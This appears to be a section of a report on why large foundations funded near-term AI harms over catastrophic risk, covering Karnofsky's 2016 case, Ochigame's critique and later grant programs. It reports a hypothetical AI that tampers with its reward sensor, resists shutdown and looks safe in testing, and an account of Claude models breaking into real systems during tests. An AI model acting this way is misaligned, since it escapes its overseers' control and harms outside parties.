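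Guessing gender is a different task from matching a face to a suspect, so the study's figures do not measure how often the police would identify the wrong person. The researchers did not follow anyone the products had harmed. They also acknowledged that skin color might not be the whole cause, since it could be correlated with facial features that were rare in the training data. But the study used official portraits, which are easy to analyze, and the researchers expected more errors with ordinary photographs. Unlike Northpointe, the companies faced no mathematical obstacle to improving results for one group without worsening them for another.

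*Gender Shades* came too late to explain the Initiative's founding or MacArthur's first grants to AI Now and the Partnership on AI. Buolamwini and Gebru ran their tests in April and May 2017 and published the results in 2018, at the fairness conference that the Initiative had helped become independent. The study could have encouraged later grants, such as Ford's in 2019. It also shows why comparing the evidence for two kinds of risk can mislead a funder. Evidence of near-term harms was growing partly because foundations were paying for the institutions and conferences that produced it, and a field with little funding will usually produce less evidence.

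### Open Philanthropy's case for advanced AI

Open Philanthropy made the opposite case in May 2016, the same month that ProPublica published its investigation. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, wrote two essays on the subject. In one, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he judged the cause by the three criteria that Open Philanthropy applied to every cause: importance (how much was at stake), neglectedness (how little other people were doing) and tractability (whether more money could help).

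Karnofsky's argument for importance was about "transformative AI", which he defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He saw two main dangers. Someone might use such a system to develop an enormously powerful weapon or other technology, or the system might cause a disaster by pursuing the wrong goal. His example of the second was a system that learns by maximizing a reward signal. Once capable enough, it might tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and try to stop anyone from shutting it down. It could seem safe in testing because it would not yet have learned enough to do this. Karnofsky thought a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely and said the risks did not apply to the AI systems of 2016.

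Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more, and was highly confident that it was at least 1 percent. He pointed to fast progress in deep learning, the method behind most of the recent advances in AI. On a standard test of image recognition, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015, below a trained person's 5.1 percent. Surveys of AI researchers gave similar forecasts, but he did not trust them much because the respondents seemed to have answered without much thought.

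Karnofsky relied more on long discussions with three young researchers who were also his friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They had tried to list the main problems standing between current systems and transformative AI, and the list did not look especially long. He admitted that an outsider could not check these conversations and that he did not expect to convince many readers. A skeptical foundation could reasonably have found such conversations much less persuasive than ProPublica's public data.

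Karnofsky considered the field neglected because he knew of only a few organizations devoted to these risks, and Elon Musk, the largest earlier donor, had turned his attention to OpenAI. He was less sure that the problem was tractable, and conceded that work on such a distant technology "could easily be futile". He had once assumed that future AI would be too different from current systems for early research to matter. He changed his mind partly because researchers had shown him problems they could already study, such as making systems easier to understand and more reliable in unfamiliar conditions. He also thought a foundation could usefully train people and build a field even if the first projects failed.

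Karnofsky compared these dangers with a more familiar one, that automation would take people's jobs and increase inequality. He gave it lower priority because he expected it to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others. None of the four large foundations is known to have published a similar comparison that reached the opposite conclusion.

### When a small chance of disaster matters more

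Karnofsky reasoned in terms of expected value, which multiplies the size of each possible result by its probability. A small chance of preventing an enormous loss can then be worth more than the certainty of preventing a smaller one.

Suppose a foundation has $1 million and two possible grants. The first will certainly save 100 lives, perhaps by making driver-assistance systems safer. The second funds research that might help prevent an AI disaster. If there is a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, as Karnofsky estimated, and a 1 percent chance that it would then kill a billion people, the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.01 × 1 billion, or one million lives. If the second grant removes a thousandth of that risk, it saves 1,000 lives in expectation, ten times as many as the first.

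Apart from Karnofsky's estimates of 10 and 1 percent, these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Chance of transformative AI | Share of the risk that the grant removes | Expected lives saved | Better grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Advanced AI |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | Neither |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | Driver assistance |
| 10% | None | 0 | Driver assistance |

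Whether the grant would work matters more here than the chance of transformative AI, which people argued about most. Even with Karnofsky's lower figure, the two grants are equally good. But if the research removes less than 1 in 10,000 of the risk, driver assistance is the better choice even at 10 percent. In 2016 nobody had a good way to tell whether the research would remove a thousandth of the risk, a hundred-thousandth or none. It could also have increased the risk. Karnofsky worried that exaggerated warnings might lead to hasty regulation and turn AI researchers against work on safety.

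Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent would make the stakes far larger. The AI grant could then be the better choice even if its chance of success were extremely small, which is a reason to be suspicious of the method. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which someone can talk you into almost anything by promising a large enough reward. Karnofsky also rejected such arguments, but he thought his own was different because 10 percent is not a tiny probability and because his investigation could have led him to a lower estimate.

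### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the disagreement is about how a funder should treat a probability with no track record. Anyone with Broward County's records could check COMPAS's predictions for thousands of people, but Karnofsky's forecast concerned a single event that might not happen until 2036, if ever. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky quoted the remark and replied that he had found no systematic argument that advanced AI was so far off. His reply is fair, since a risk isn't zero just because someone refuses to estimate it. But a funder who trusts rough estimates will often end up backing whichever danger has the most imaginative advocates. AI's progress since then makes the forecast look far more reasonable, though the foundations could not have known that in 2017.

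The two sides also disagree about whether anyone can do useful work on a system before it exists. Someone who wanted to fix COMPAS could examine it, while a safety researcher in 2016 had to guess what future systems would look like. Yet some of the work Karnofsky wanted overlapped with the Initiative's grants on making AI decisions understandable. A cautious foundation could have funded such research, knowing it would probably be useful even if transformative AI never arrived.

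Neglect by other funders is harder to interpret. Karnofsky took it to mean that an extra dollar would go further, because the most promising projects still lacked money, but it can also be a sign that there is little worth funding. He admitted that there were few "shovel-ready" projects and that finding more would take a lot of senior staff time. He also believed that Open Philanthropy was unusually well placed to find them because of its ties to AI researchers and to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Ford had no such advantage, but it knew many civil-rights organizations. Once Open Philanthropy had started to fill the gap, another foundation could have accepted all of Karnofsky's reasoning and still thought its own money would do more good elsewhere.

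Work on near-term harms was also neglected. Research on fairness in machine learning was still a small field in 2016, and Hwang later defended the Initiative's grants by saying that their subjects were underfunded. Neglect was therefore a reason to fund both kinds of work, and cannot by itself explain why the foundations spent almost nothing on catastrophic risk.

Some people would reject the whole calculation. A defendant kept in jail because of a biased risk score has a claim to help now, and someone who cares mainly about justice may not think a small chance of saving strangers in the future outweighs that claim. However, this argument does not depend on how good the evidence is, and it fits the foundations' missions better.

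### What the funders said at the time

If better evidence had decided the matter, we might expect the founders to have said so in January 2017. Omidyar Network's launch announcement did not mention ProPublica, Tesla, Brexit or the election, and nobody it quoted compared the evidence for different risks. Hoffman worried that the data and code behind important decisions were "largely invisible", which is almost the opposite of saying that the harms were well documented. Pierre Omidyar was struck by the speed of progress and wanted people to think about ethics "from the earliest stages of design", which would have been an equally good reason to start early on advanced AI.

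The Knight Foundation likewise explained the fund's goal through everyday uses of AI. How common AI had become was a reason to favor work on systems already in use, but a foundation could give that reason without having measured the harm those systems do, or having considered catastrophic risk and found the evidence lacking.

More explicit reasons came later. Etulain and colleagues wrote their account of the 2016 events in 2022, after interviewing people about decisions they had made five years earlier. The influence of ProPublica's investigation was well known by then, so the account could easily have overstated its role. Asked in an interview with Fortune (2025) about AI pioneers who now saw the technology as a threat to humanity, Hoffman said he compares risks with that of driving to the airport and does not worry much about those of a similar size. He did not say that he had held this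 view in 2017 or that it had guided his $10 million gift.

The Initiative's founders could easily have heard that other donors were worried about catastrophe, though we do not know whether they ever discussed it. In September 2016 the philanthropy press covered Open Philanthropy's decision in *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. When the Initiative opened, *As Concern Grows, Another Philanthropy-Backed AI Watchdog Launches* listed it alongside the Future of Life Institute, as though the two belonged to the same movement.

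The timing also limits how much the evidence can explain. Ford and MacArthur were both funding work on automated decisions by 2014, two years before ProPublica's investigation, so the 2016 evidence mostly confirmed a concern they already had. It could have mattered more to the Initiative, whose founders were choosing their subjects that year.

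## The view that personal networks and industry interests set the agenda

A small group of people set up the Initiative, and several of them had known each other for years. This suggests two more explanations for its focus on near-term harms. One is that funders gave money to people they already knew, most of whom studied such harms. The other is that technology companies preferred this kind of research because it helped them avoid binding laws. Either could be true without the other, since old colleagues can fund each other without company involvement, and a company can influence researchers it has never met by paying for their conferences.

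### Ito, Palfrey and their colleagues

Joi Ito had ties to nearly every part of the Initiative. He directed the Media Lab, sat on the fund's governing board and held a visiting professorship at Harvard Law School. The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) reports that he was also on the boards of Knight and MacArthur until 2019. MacArthur's board approves the foundation's larger grants, so Ito may have had a vote on those to AI Now and the Partnership on AI, of which the Media Lab was a member. Neither foundation is known to have disclosed whether he voted on AI grants or recused himself, as board members with a conflict of interest usually do.

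John Palfrey linked some of the same institutions over a longer period. He ran the Berkman Center, as it was then called, from 2002 to 2008, when MacArthur was one of its funders, and he became chairman of Knight's board in 2014, according to the Harvard Gazette. He was therefore chairman when Knight gave money to a fund anchored at the center. He became president of MacArthur in 2019, and in Berkman Klein Center's *John Palfrey takes over the MacArthur Foundation as its sixth president* (2019), he recalls that being a grantee was "certainly a way we got to know the work of the foundation". While president, he also chaired Knight's board and sat on Berkman Klein's for a time, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Our People*.

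Some ties were older. Palfrey wrote *Born Digital*, a book about young people and the internet, with Urs Gasser, who later became one of the fund's principals. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences dates the revised edition to 2016, the year before the fund opened. Ito and Jonathan Zittrain, another principal, appeared together at a Berkman Klein Center event in December 2008.

Most of these people had become known for their work on the internet. MacArthur had paid the Berkman Center to study how young people learn online and how governments censor websites. People with that background could easily see AI as the next stage of the same subject and look first at news, privacy and fairness, rather than at how machines more capable than people might behave.

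But Palfrey arrived at MacArthur more than two years after it began funding AI Now and the Partnership, so his career can't explain those grants. Personal ties may not explain Knight's choice of Berkman Klein either, since a foundation devoted to journalism and democracy had good reasons to choose it even if Knight's chairman had never worked there.

### Grants close to home

The Initiative's informal way of finding grantees gave these ties more influence. Before the fund made any grants, the Knight Foundation announced that its research partners would include members of a global network of internet research centers. Berkman Klein and ITS Rio held their symposium on that network's behalf.

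Several network grants went to projects that had started at the anchor institutions or worked closely with them. Etulain and colleagues list $100,000 for Digital Asia Hub, an offshoot of Berkman Klein, in addition to the $1.3 million for other Harvard programs. The Data Nutrition Project, which makes labels describing the flaws in a dataset, received $230,000 after starting in a program that the two anchors ran together. CivilServant, which studies online harassment, received $275,000, and the Media Lab had included its early results in reports to the Initiative. These grants total about $1.9 million, almost a quarter of the money for network grants.

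Personal contacts therefore seem to explain a good deal about which groups received money. They explain less convincingly why almost none of it went to work on catastrophic risk, because the founders' contacts included people who worried about it. Hwang, the Initiative's director, commented on the survey by Zhang and Dafoe, as did Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy and Jack Clark of OpenAI. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, taught physics at MIT, a short walk from Ito's office. The Initiative's leaders may have trusted such people less than their old colleagues, but could easily have reached them.

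The departures of Ito and Hwang in 2019 are a limited test of how much networks mattered, because the Initiative had little money left for anyone new to redirect. It had made 9 grants in 2017, 15 in 2018 and 14 in 2019. Ito resigned from MIT and both foundations' boards after the press revealed that he had accepted money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein for the lab and for his own investment funds. Epstein was not one of the Initiative's donors.

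MacArthur is a slightly better test of whether personal networks mattered. Ito left its board and Palfrey became its president in 2019, and the next year it renewed its support for Data & Society and the Partnership. The framing stayed the same after the leadership changed, which counts a little against the importance of networks. However, Eric Sears still worked on the technology grants, and a program officer's contacts probably matter more to most grantees than a board member's.

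### Ochigame's argument about "ethical AI"

Rodrigo Ochigame made a more serious charge in The Intercept in December 2019. Ochigame had worked for 14 months as a graduate student researcher in Ito's group on AI ethics, and left on the day Ito published his first apology over Epstein. Ochigame argued that talk of "ethical AI", which Ito did much to promote, was "aligned strategically" with Silicon Valley's effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues reprinted the essay in *Economies of Virtue* (2022), with a note that Ochigame had declined payment. Pierre Omidyar, one of the Initiative's two largest donors, also funded The Intercept, so the outlet had no obvious reason to attack the Initiative.

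In Ochigame's account, a government worried about a technology can leave companies to follow voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost them little, or restrict or ban the technology. Ochigame argues that companies support the first two options but oppose bans. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias. A large company may prefer a mild law to none, since it can afford the specialists needed to comply.

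Research on fairness could help companies argue for milder laws. If the problem with facial recognition is that it works badly on darker-skinned women, a company can offer to fix that, and legislators may never ask whether the police should have the technology at all. Ochigame notes that Microsoft, Facebook, Google and IBM announced ethical principles or fairness tools in 2018, when they were facing scandals over personal data and government contracts. These corporate projects often cited research that the fund had supported. Hwang had come to the fund from Google, and Google, Facebook and Microsoft also sponsored the fairness conference that the fund helped establish.

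Another example is Cynthia Dwork, the computer scientist who was lead author of an influential 2012 Microsoft paper on fairness in algorithms. She told Ochigame that she had long cared about discriminatory advertising, and that her managers encouraged the research because they wanted an advertising service "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame accepts that Dwork's motives were honest. Her story shows how a company can steer research without asking anyone to lie. But it is weaker evidence that Microsoft wanted to escape the law, because a service that didn't discriminate would also have obeyed the law.

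### The Partnership on AI and California's bail bill

The most detailed evidence concerns S.B. 10, a California bill that abolished cash bail and expanded the use of risk scores in deciding whom to jail before trial. It also required the state's Judicial Council to address any bias in the scores. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked its academic members to contribute to a statement for the council.

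Ochigame and three colleagues objected. Their research had led them to oppose risk scores altogether, partly because of flaws in arrest data. The Partnership's draft instead listed minimum requirements, such as checking the data for bias, training users and evaluating the scores afterward. One colleague warned Ito by email that the draft would "validate" the scores by treating their faults as technical. Another complained that neither MIT nor the ACLU had any power in the Partnership and that their membership only made it look legitimate. Ochigame urged Ito to leave and form a rival alliance.

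Ito seems to have agreed with the criticism but not with the remedy. He wrote to David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma, that the Partnership's companies "water down stuff we try to say" about algorithms that work badly, such as pretrial risk scores. At a January 2019 meeting that Ochigame attended, Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Both claimed to have started with better intentions. The Media Lab stayed in the Partnership. Ochigame suspects that friendly criticism was useful to Ito, who was asking some of the same executives for money and had described Siegel as a "potential funder".

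The Partnership did change its statement, adding in the final version that many experts thought no one should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame considers this a small concession, easy to make because none of the Partnership's big companies sold pretrial risk scores. But that fact also weakens the example, because it means the companies had little commercial reason to defend the scores. We might also expect a timid statement from any large group whose members disagree.

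Independent scholars also disagreed about the scores. *Applied Ethical and Governance Challenges in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Ito, 2019) describes a course that Ito taught with Zittrain, in which students read work by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein in favor of using algorithms for such decisions. Someone could support better risk scores without encouragement from a technology company. Ochigame had volunteered with Critical Resistance, one of the groups campaigning against the scores, and disclosed this in the essay.

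### From the Partnership to the Initiative

The emails and meetings are good evidence about the Partnership, and Ito's own words are hard to dismiss. But the Partnership was separate from the Initiative, and Ochigame relies much more on inference to connect them.

| Claim | Ochigame's evidence | How well it supports the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Partnership treated risk scores as a problem that better technical standards could fix | Its statement and colleagues' emails | Well |
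| Ito privately thought the Partnership diluted criticism | His message to Siegel and the meeting with Suleyman | Well, although Ochigame chose which messages to quote |
| Companies used the fund's research to promote voluntary ethics | Citations in corporate projects, without a count | Partly |
| Companies influenced what the fund supported | Hwang's old job, shared sponsors and Ito's meetings with executives | Weakly |
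| Most well-funded work on "ethical AI" suited the industry | Ochigame's own judgment of the field | Weakly |

Ochigame cites no message in which a company asks the fund to make or refuse a grant. Companies may have had influence without sending one, since grantees who hope to work with Google can work out what it would rather not read. But the same evidence would exist if the fund had hired people with industry knowledge simply for their expertise in the subject.

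The Initiative also paid for research that went against the Partnership's approach. The publications listed by Etulain and colleagues include "Interventions over Predictions", a 2018 paper by Chelsea Barabas, Ito, Zittrain and two others. It argued that the main ethical question about risk scores was their purpose rather than their accuracy or bias, and that courts would do better to study what drives people to crime. Ochigame's own research at the lab may have depended on the same money.

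### The Initiative as a counterweight

Supporting the ACLU of Massachusetts, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Access Now would have made little sense for a fund meant to protect companies from binding law. Ochigame cites Somerville's ban as the kind of strict law that industry opposed, and Somerville was probably one of the places where the ACLU's campaign succeeded. According to Etulain and colleagues, the Boston City Council also voted unanimously in October 2021 to put surveillance technology under its oversight after pressure from the ACLU.

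The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the ACLU of Pennsylvania filed a brief supporting a defendant who wanted to challenge software that analyzes DNA. The court ruled that the defendant's rights outweighed the software company's interest in secrecy, and ordered the company to show its code to the defense. Access Now worked on Europe's data protection law, which is among the most binding laws on technology.

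Access Now, which the Initiative had supported, came to share part of Ochigame's view. It had joined the Partnership, the industry's main ethics group, but resigned in October 2020, saying publicly that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies".

The three organizations received $935,000, or 4 percent of the Initiative's grants. The Initiative therefore did fund some opponents of the industry, but these grants are little evidence about the other 96 percent. Some of the larger grantees had friendlier relations with companies. In 2018, before Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress, people from both anchor institutions attended a dinner with him to discuss content moderation and AI. Facebook also adopted Berkman Klein's teaching materials on AI and translated them into more than 30 languages. Such contacts can improve a company's conduct, its reputation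 or both.

The Initiative's leaders told the evaluators that they had meant it to be a counterweight to industry. Knight had already contrasted the fund with "industry-driven" efforts in 2017, so the leaders did not invent this in response to Ochigame. But they were thinking mostly about resources. Zittrain worried that the greatest advances would come from "whoever has the data or the most PhDs", which meant the big companies. Funding university research helps with that problem, but a professor who takes no money from Google may still prefer regulation that Google would accept.

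Ito and Suleyman did not respond when The Intercept asked for comment, and neither is known to have answered the charge since. Microsoft declined to comment on Dwork's account. Etulain and colleagues interviewed Ito in January 2022 and cite him on the Massachusetts risk-score bill. Ito had shown some doubts in public before the essay appeared, in a November 2018 lecture at Harvard titled *The Limits of Ethical A.I.* (Ito, 2018).

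A milder version of Ochigame's argument involves no corporate strategy. Phan and colleagues argue that falling public support for universities pushes researchers toward whatever subjects attract money. They admit that they felt this pressure when they applied for the small Australian grant behind their book, because they knew AI ethics was easy to fund. In the same way, $23 million for near-term harms could have drawn scholars to the subject even if no company cared what they wrote. The next foundation would then have found good proposals on fairness more easily than good proposals on catastrophic risk.

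### Technology money and catastrophic risk

Even if Ochigame is right about the companies, the argument does not explain why catastrophic risk received so little funding. A fund free of corporate influence might have funded more radical work and still ignored human extinction. Ochigame wanted funders to support bans on harmful technology and groups fighting the expansion of jails. Ochigame comes closest to discussing a danger to civilization when mentioning, with obvious scorn, a talk by Henry Kissinger on "How the Enlightenment Ends".

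It isn't clear which kind of research the companies should have preferred. They might have feared that warnings of catastrophe would lead to limits on building advanced AI, which would cost them far more than a bias test. Or they might have welcomed a debate about future machines because it would distract people from the products they were already selling, as some critics have accused existential-risk research of doing. If industry interest can explain a preference for either subject, it doesn't do much to explain why the foundations chose present harms.

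The companies gave the subject some attention through their Partnership on AI, which worked on safety-critical AI. Elon Musk and Dustin Moskovitz, who paid for much of the early work on catastrophic risk, had also made their fortunes in technology.

Reid Hoffman gave money to both sides. In a December 2015 statement republished by the Future of Life Institute (2015), OpenAI listed him as one of its first donors, alongside Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business. The donors committed $1 billion in total, but the statement does not give Hoffman's share. OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years. Rappler reported that OpenAI also warned it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI "could damage society if built or used incorrectly".

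Thirteen months later Hoffman put $10 million into a fund that hardly addressed the danger from advanced AI. He plainly knew about the danger, and it did not deter him from giving. He may have thought that OpenAI would handle advanced AI and that the fund should deal with systems already in use, but he is not known to have said so. His gift to OpenAI is also ambiguous, because OpenAI wanted to build advanced AI as well as make it safe. Hoffman also had a commercial interest in the industry's future, since he sat on Microsoft's board.

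The industry explanation is weaker still for the older foundations. Ford's fortune came from cars and MacArthur's mostly from insurance, not from the companies building AI. Ford also relied on civil-rights groups it had known for years rather than on the circle around the Media Lab and Berkman Klein. Yet it too funded AI Now and the Partnership, and it focused on the same kind of harms. Companies may have influenced Ford indirectly by helping to fund organizations it later supported, but Ford had been concerned about automated decisions since 2010, before most of those organizations existed.

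## Whether the framing changed as AI systems became more capable

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, as the Initiative was ending, and AI systems have become far more capable since. The foundations' later funding is therefore a test of whether they chose their framing because of the evidence or because of their missions. They should have moved some money to catastrophic risk in response to stronger signs of danger only if they had based their framing on evidence.

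The test is imperfect because evidence of near-term harms grew too. In October 2025, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) listed deepfake videos, AI's demand for electricity, fears for entry-level jobs and harm to children who use chatbots for companionship. A foundation guided purely by evidence might have spent more on both kinds of risk. Continued spending on near-term harms therefore shows little about whether the framing changed. A better test is whether any of the foundations added work on severe dangers.

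### The evidence after 2022

Donors focused on AI's present harms and those focused on catastrophic risk differed about as much in 2023 as they had in 2016. The case for catastrophic risk still rested largely on expert opinion. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, warned in 2023 of a "risk of extinction" from AI. Open Philanthropy had provided most of the center's funding, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good*, while Ford had started a fund that supported work to counter algorithmic bias against disabled people.

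By 2026 there was direct evidence that AI systems could cause damage nobody had asked for. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

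Lawmakers who sponsored three state laws on the most advanced AI models called such behavior a "warning shot" in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026), a longtime AI safety researcher, went further, saying there was now a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A break-in during a test is still far less serious than mass death, and Christiano's forecast of when AI might fully automate AI research ranged from several months to several years. But researchers now had real incidents to study, and Karnofsky had none to show a skeptical foundation in 2016.

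At least one funder cited this kind of evidence. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, pointed to an Anthropic model's ability to breach computer networks and wrote that severe risks from AI "are no longer hypothetical". But it was already interested in global catastrophes, so focusing on these risks was a smaller change for it than it would have been for Ford or MacArthur.

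The large foundations made all their biggest commitments on AI before Anthropic disclosed the first of these break-ins on July 30, 2026, so they can only have been responding to earlier evidence, such as the rapid progress of chatbots and the warnings of prominent researchers. It is too soon to know how they will respond to the events of that summer.

### Two joint commitments

In November 2023 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, pledged more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. The Ford Foundation listed five areas: democracy and rights, innovation for the public good, workers, transparency and accountability, and international rules. Vice President Kamala Harris had identified the same areas that day, so they partly reflect what the Biden administration wanted. The foundations also spoke of aligning their grants and building on existing work, and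 they might have spent some of the $200 million anyway.

The framing changed little after ChatGPT's release. The announcement listed national and international security among the things AI threatened, but the projects it described dealt with elections, discrimination and labor. Even interpretability, which also interests safety researchers, was listed as part of holding companies accountable for "racial, social, and economic bias". Darren Walker, Ford's president, credited years of work by grantees who put equity and justice at the center of technology policy.

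In October 2025, the same three foundations and seven others launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million commitment. That averages $10 million a year for each foundation, which members can spend through their own grants as well as a pooled fund. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five priorities: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. Each member must fund at least one.

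These priorities look much like the members' existing causes. Mellon and Doris Duke support the arts and humanities, Lumina works on education, and Ford and Omidyar Network work on inequality. This is what one would expect if foundations chose AI work to fit their missions. Fashion may explain why so many of them took up AI at once, but it doesn't explain why each took up a different part of it.

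Security was the priority that could most easily have covered catastrophic risk. The founders acknowledged that people were worried about national security, but their examples of the priority were driverless cars and automated credit decisions. Both would have fit well into the Initiative's plans in 2017.

Humanity AI announced its first pooled grants on May 12, 2026 (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026). Of the more than $18 million announced, it had awarded $8 million. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten organizations that received $500,000 each and a $3 million project, led by Data & Society, to give communities a say in how others build and use AI. The project was to begin with meetings in public libraries.

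AI Now, the Distributed AI Research Institute, the Partnership on AI and the Data & Society project together received $4.5 million, or 56 percent of the total. Large foundations had supported all four organizations by 2022. The personal networks of 2017 can't fully explain this, since the pooled fund had new members and a new manager, but the newcomers probably relied on past grantees' long records. The Council on Foreign Relations, which received $500,000 for analysis of "consequential AI issues", and the Partnership were both free to study catastrophic risk, but neither grant required it.

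The other $10 million was for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) launched on September 10. More than half of the pooled money announced by then would therefore go to applicants in open competition, compared with 3 percent of the Initiative's grants. But the call covered only education, labor and culture, not democracy or security. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) also excludes projects that are mainly research. A laboratory studying how people might lose control of advanced systems still had no competition to enter, although a union could apply for money to resist AI surveillance at work.

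One partner in both commitments, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, went further on its own. It gave $450,000 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together leading scientists from different countries to work on reducing AI's risks. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists the $300,000 grant from 2025 as a special initiative and the $150,000 grant from 2026 under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". Packard evidently funded AI safety through a program on rights, which suggests that such a mission did not rule out funding this work.

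### Omidyar Network's ranking of risks

Omidyar Network is the only one of the four foundations known to have publicly ranked near-term harms against existential risk. *Bending Generative AI's Trajectory Toward a Responsible Technology Future*, which it published in September 2023, calls for steering generative AI away from "both current and extreme harms", with examples ranging from biased decisions to bioweapons. Omidyar Network's 2018 toolkit for engineers had not covered dangers on the scale of bioweapons.

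Two months later OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Anamitra Deb, who ran Omidyar Network's technology program, used the crisis in *Open AI saga raises important questions about the future of generative AI* to explain how the organization saw the dispute over risk. Deb described one camp that wanted regulation to focus only on long-term harms and another that wanted it to address known harms. Deb thought nobody could guard against long-term risks without first confronting present harms. In 2024 Mike Kubzansky, the organization's chief executive, made a similar case against choosing sides, though he still put present harms first.

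In December 2023 Omidyar Network committed $30 million, prioritizing immediate risks over existential ones. Axios' *Scoop* reports that earlier that fall Omidyar had commissioned focus groups from FGS Global, a communications firm, to help choose projects. The participants wanted immediate harms such as "racial bias, deepfakes and protecting IP" to come first.

Axios does not report who took part, how many there were or what the firm asked them. Even a well-run focus group shows what people care about, not how likely a disaster is or how bad it would be. The result is believable, since Zhang and Dafoe had found similar priorities in their survey. But Omidyar Network had already made broad public participation one of its principles in September, so the groups may have confirmed a preference its staff already had.

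This is still a clear case of a large funder weighing existential risk and putting it second. But it came almost seven years after Omidyar Network's $10 million gift to the Initiative, and by then existential risk was a much harder subject to avoid, so it doesn't show whether anyone there had made the comparison in 2017.

The first recipients reflected the ranking. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American labor federation, was to bring workers' experiences of AI to legislators. The Economic Security Project and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator were to design public alternatives to commercial AI. Humane Intelligence received money for auditing AI systems and for red-teaming them, or deliberately trying to make them misbehave. The Collective Intelligence Project was to hold "AI Alignment Assemblies", public forums named with safety researchers' term for making AI do what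 people intend. Several of these methods could also help with severe risks, but Omidyar Network funded them mainly to widen participation.

More grants of this kind followed. In May 2024 Omidyar Network and two California foundations committed money to equity in AI (Kapor Foundation, Omidyar Network and San Francisco Foundation, *National Funders Commit $25M*, 2024). Omidyar Network also supported a project on AI and identity at the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank. The institute's *The Generative Identity Initiative* (2025) thanks a member of Omidyar Network's "cultures of belonging" team. The institute also studies "technology-derived existential threats to society", so Omidyar Network chose to fund identity work at an organization that also worked on catastrophic risk.

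### Omidyar Network and the safety laws

Omidyar Network moved further toward addressing catastrophic risk in its lobbying than in its grants. In September 2025 it backed S.B. 53, a California bill requiring large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. In a statement for Omidyar Network, Kubzansky (2025) praised the bill's public computing resources, whistleblower protections and transparency rules, but did not mention catastrophe. When the governor signed the bill later that month, Omidyar Network thanked Encode, a youth-led AI policy group, along with consumer and open-government groups.

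The clearer sign came on October 27, when Omidyar Network (2025) endorsed New York's RAISE Act and this time presented severe harm as a main reason for the law. It said the bill would require safety plans against "widespread harm, automated crime, or the development of bioweapons". Companies would also have to report when a system behaved dangerously or was stolen, and the state's attorney general could take violators to court. Kubzansky compared the plans to seat belts and drug trials.

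But an endorsement costs much less than a grant program, and this was one of many. Earlier that month, Omidyar Network (2025) had welcomed nine California laws on AI, which it said would help consumers, workers and families. In December, when President Trump issued an order against state AI laws, Kubzansky named children, jobs and costs as the public's worries in a statement for Omidyar Network. In June 2026, Deb wrote to a California senator in support of a voluntary system in which accredited experts would check AI models against safety standards. In *SB 813 (McNerney) California AI Standards and Safety Commission*, Deb (2026) mentioned preventable harms from misuse but not losing control of AI.

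Omidyar Network's allies may have influenced it as much as the evidence did. Economic Security California Action, an affiliate of the Economic Security Project, co-sponsored an earlier safety bill, S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The group's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) says the bill would have protected people from "extreme harm" and created CalCompute, a public cloud for AI research. The group then co-sponsored S.B. 53, and the Economic Security Project (2025) again presented CalCompute alongside the bill's transparency rules. Someone who cared mainly about the power of large technology companies could support both bills for the public cloud alone.

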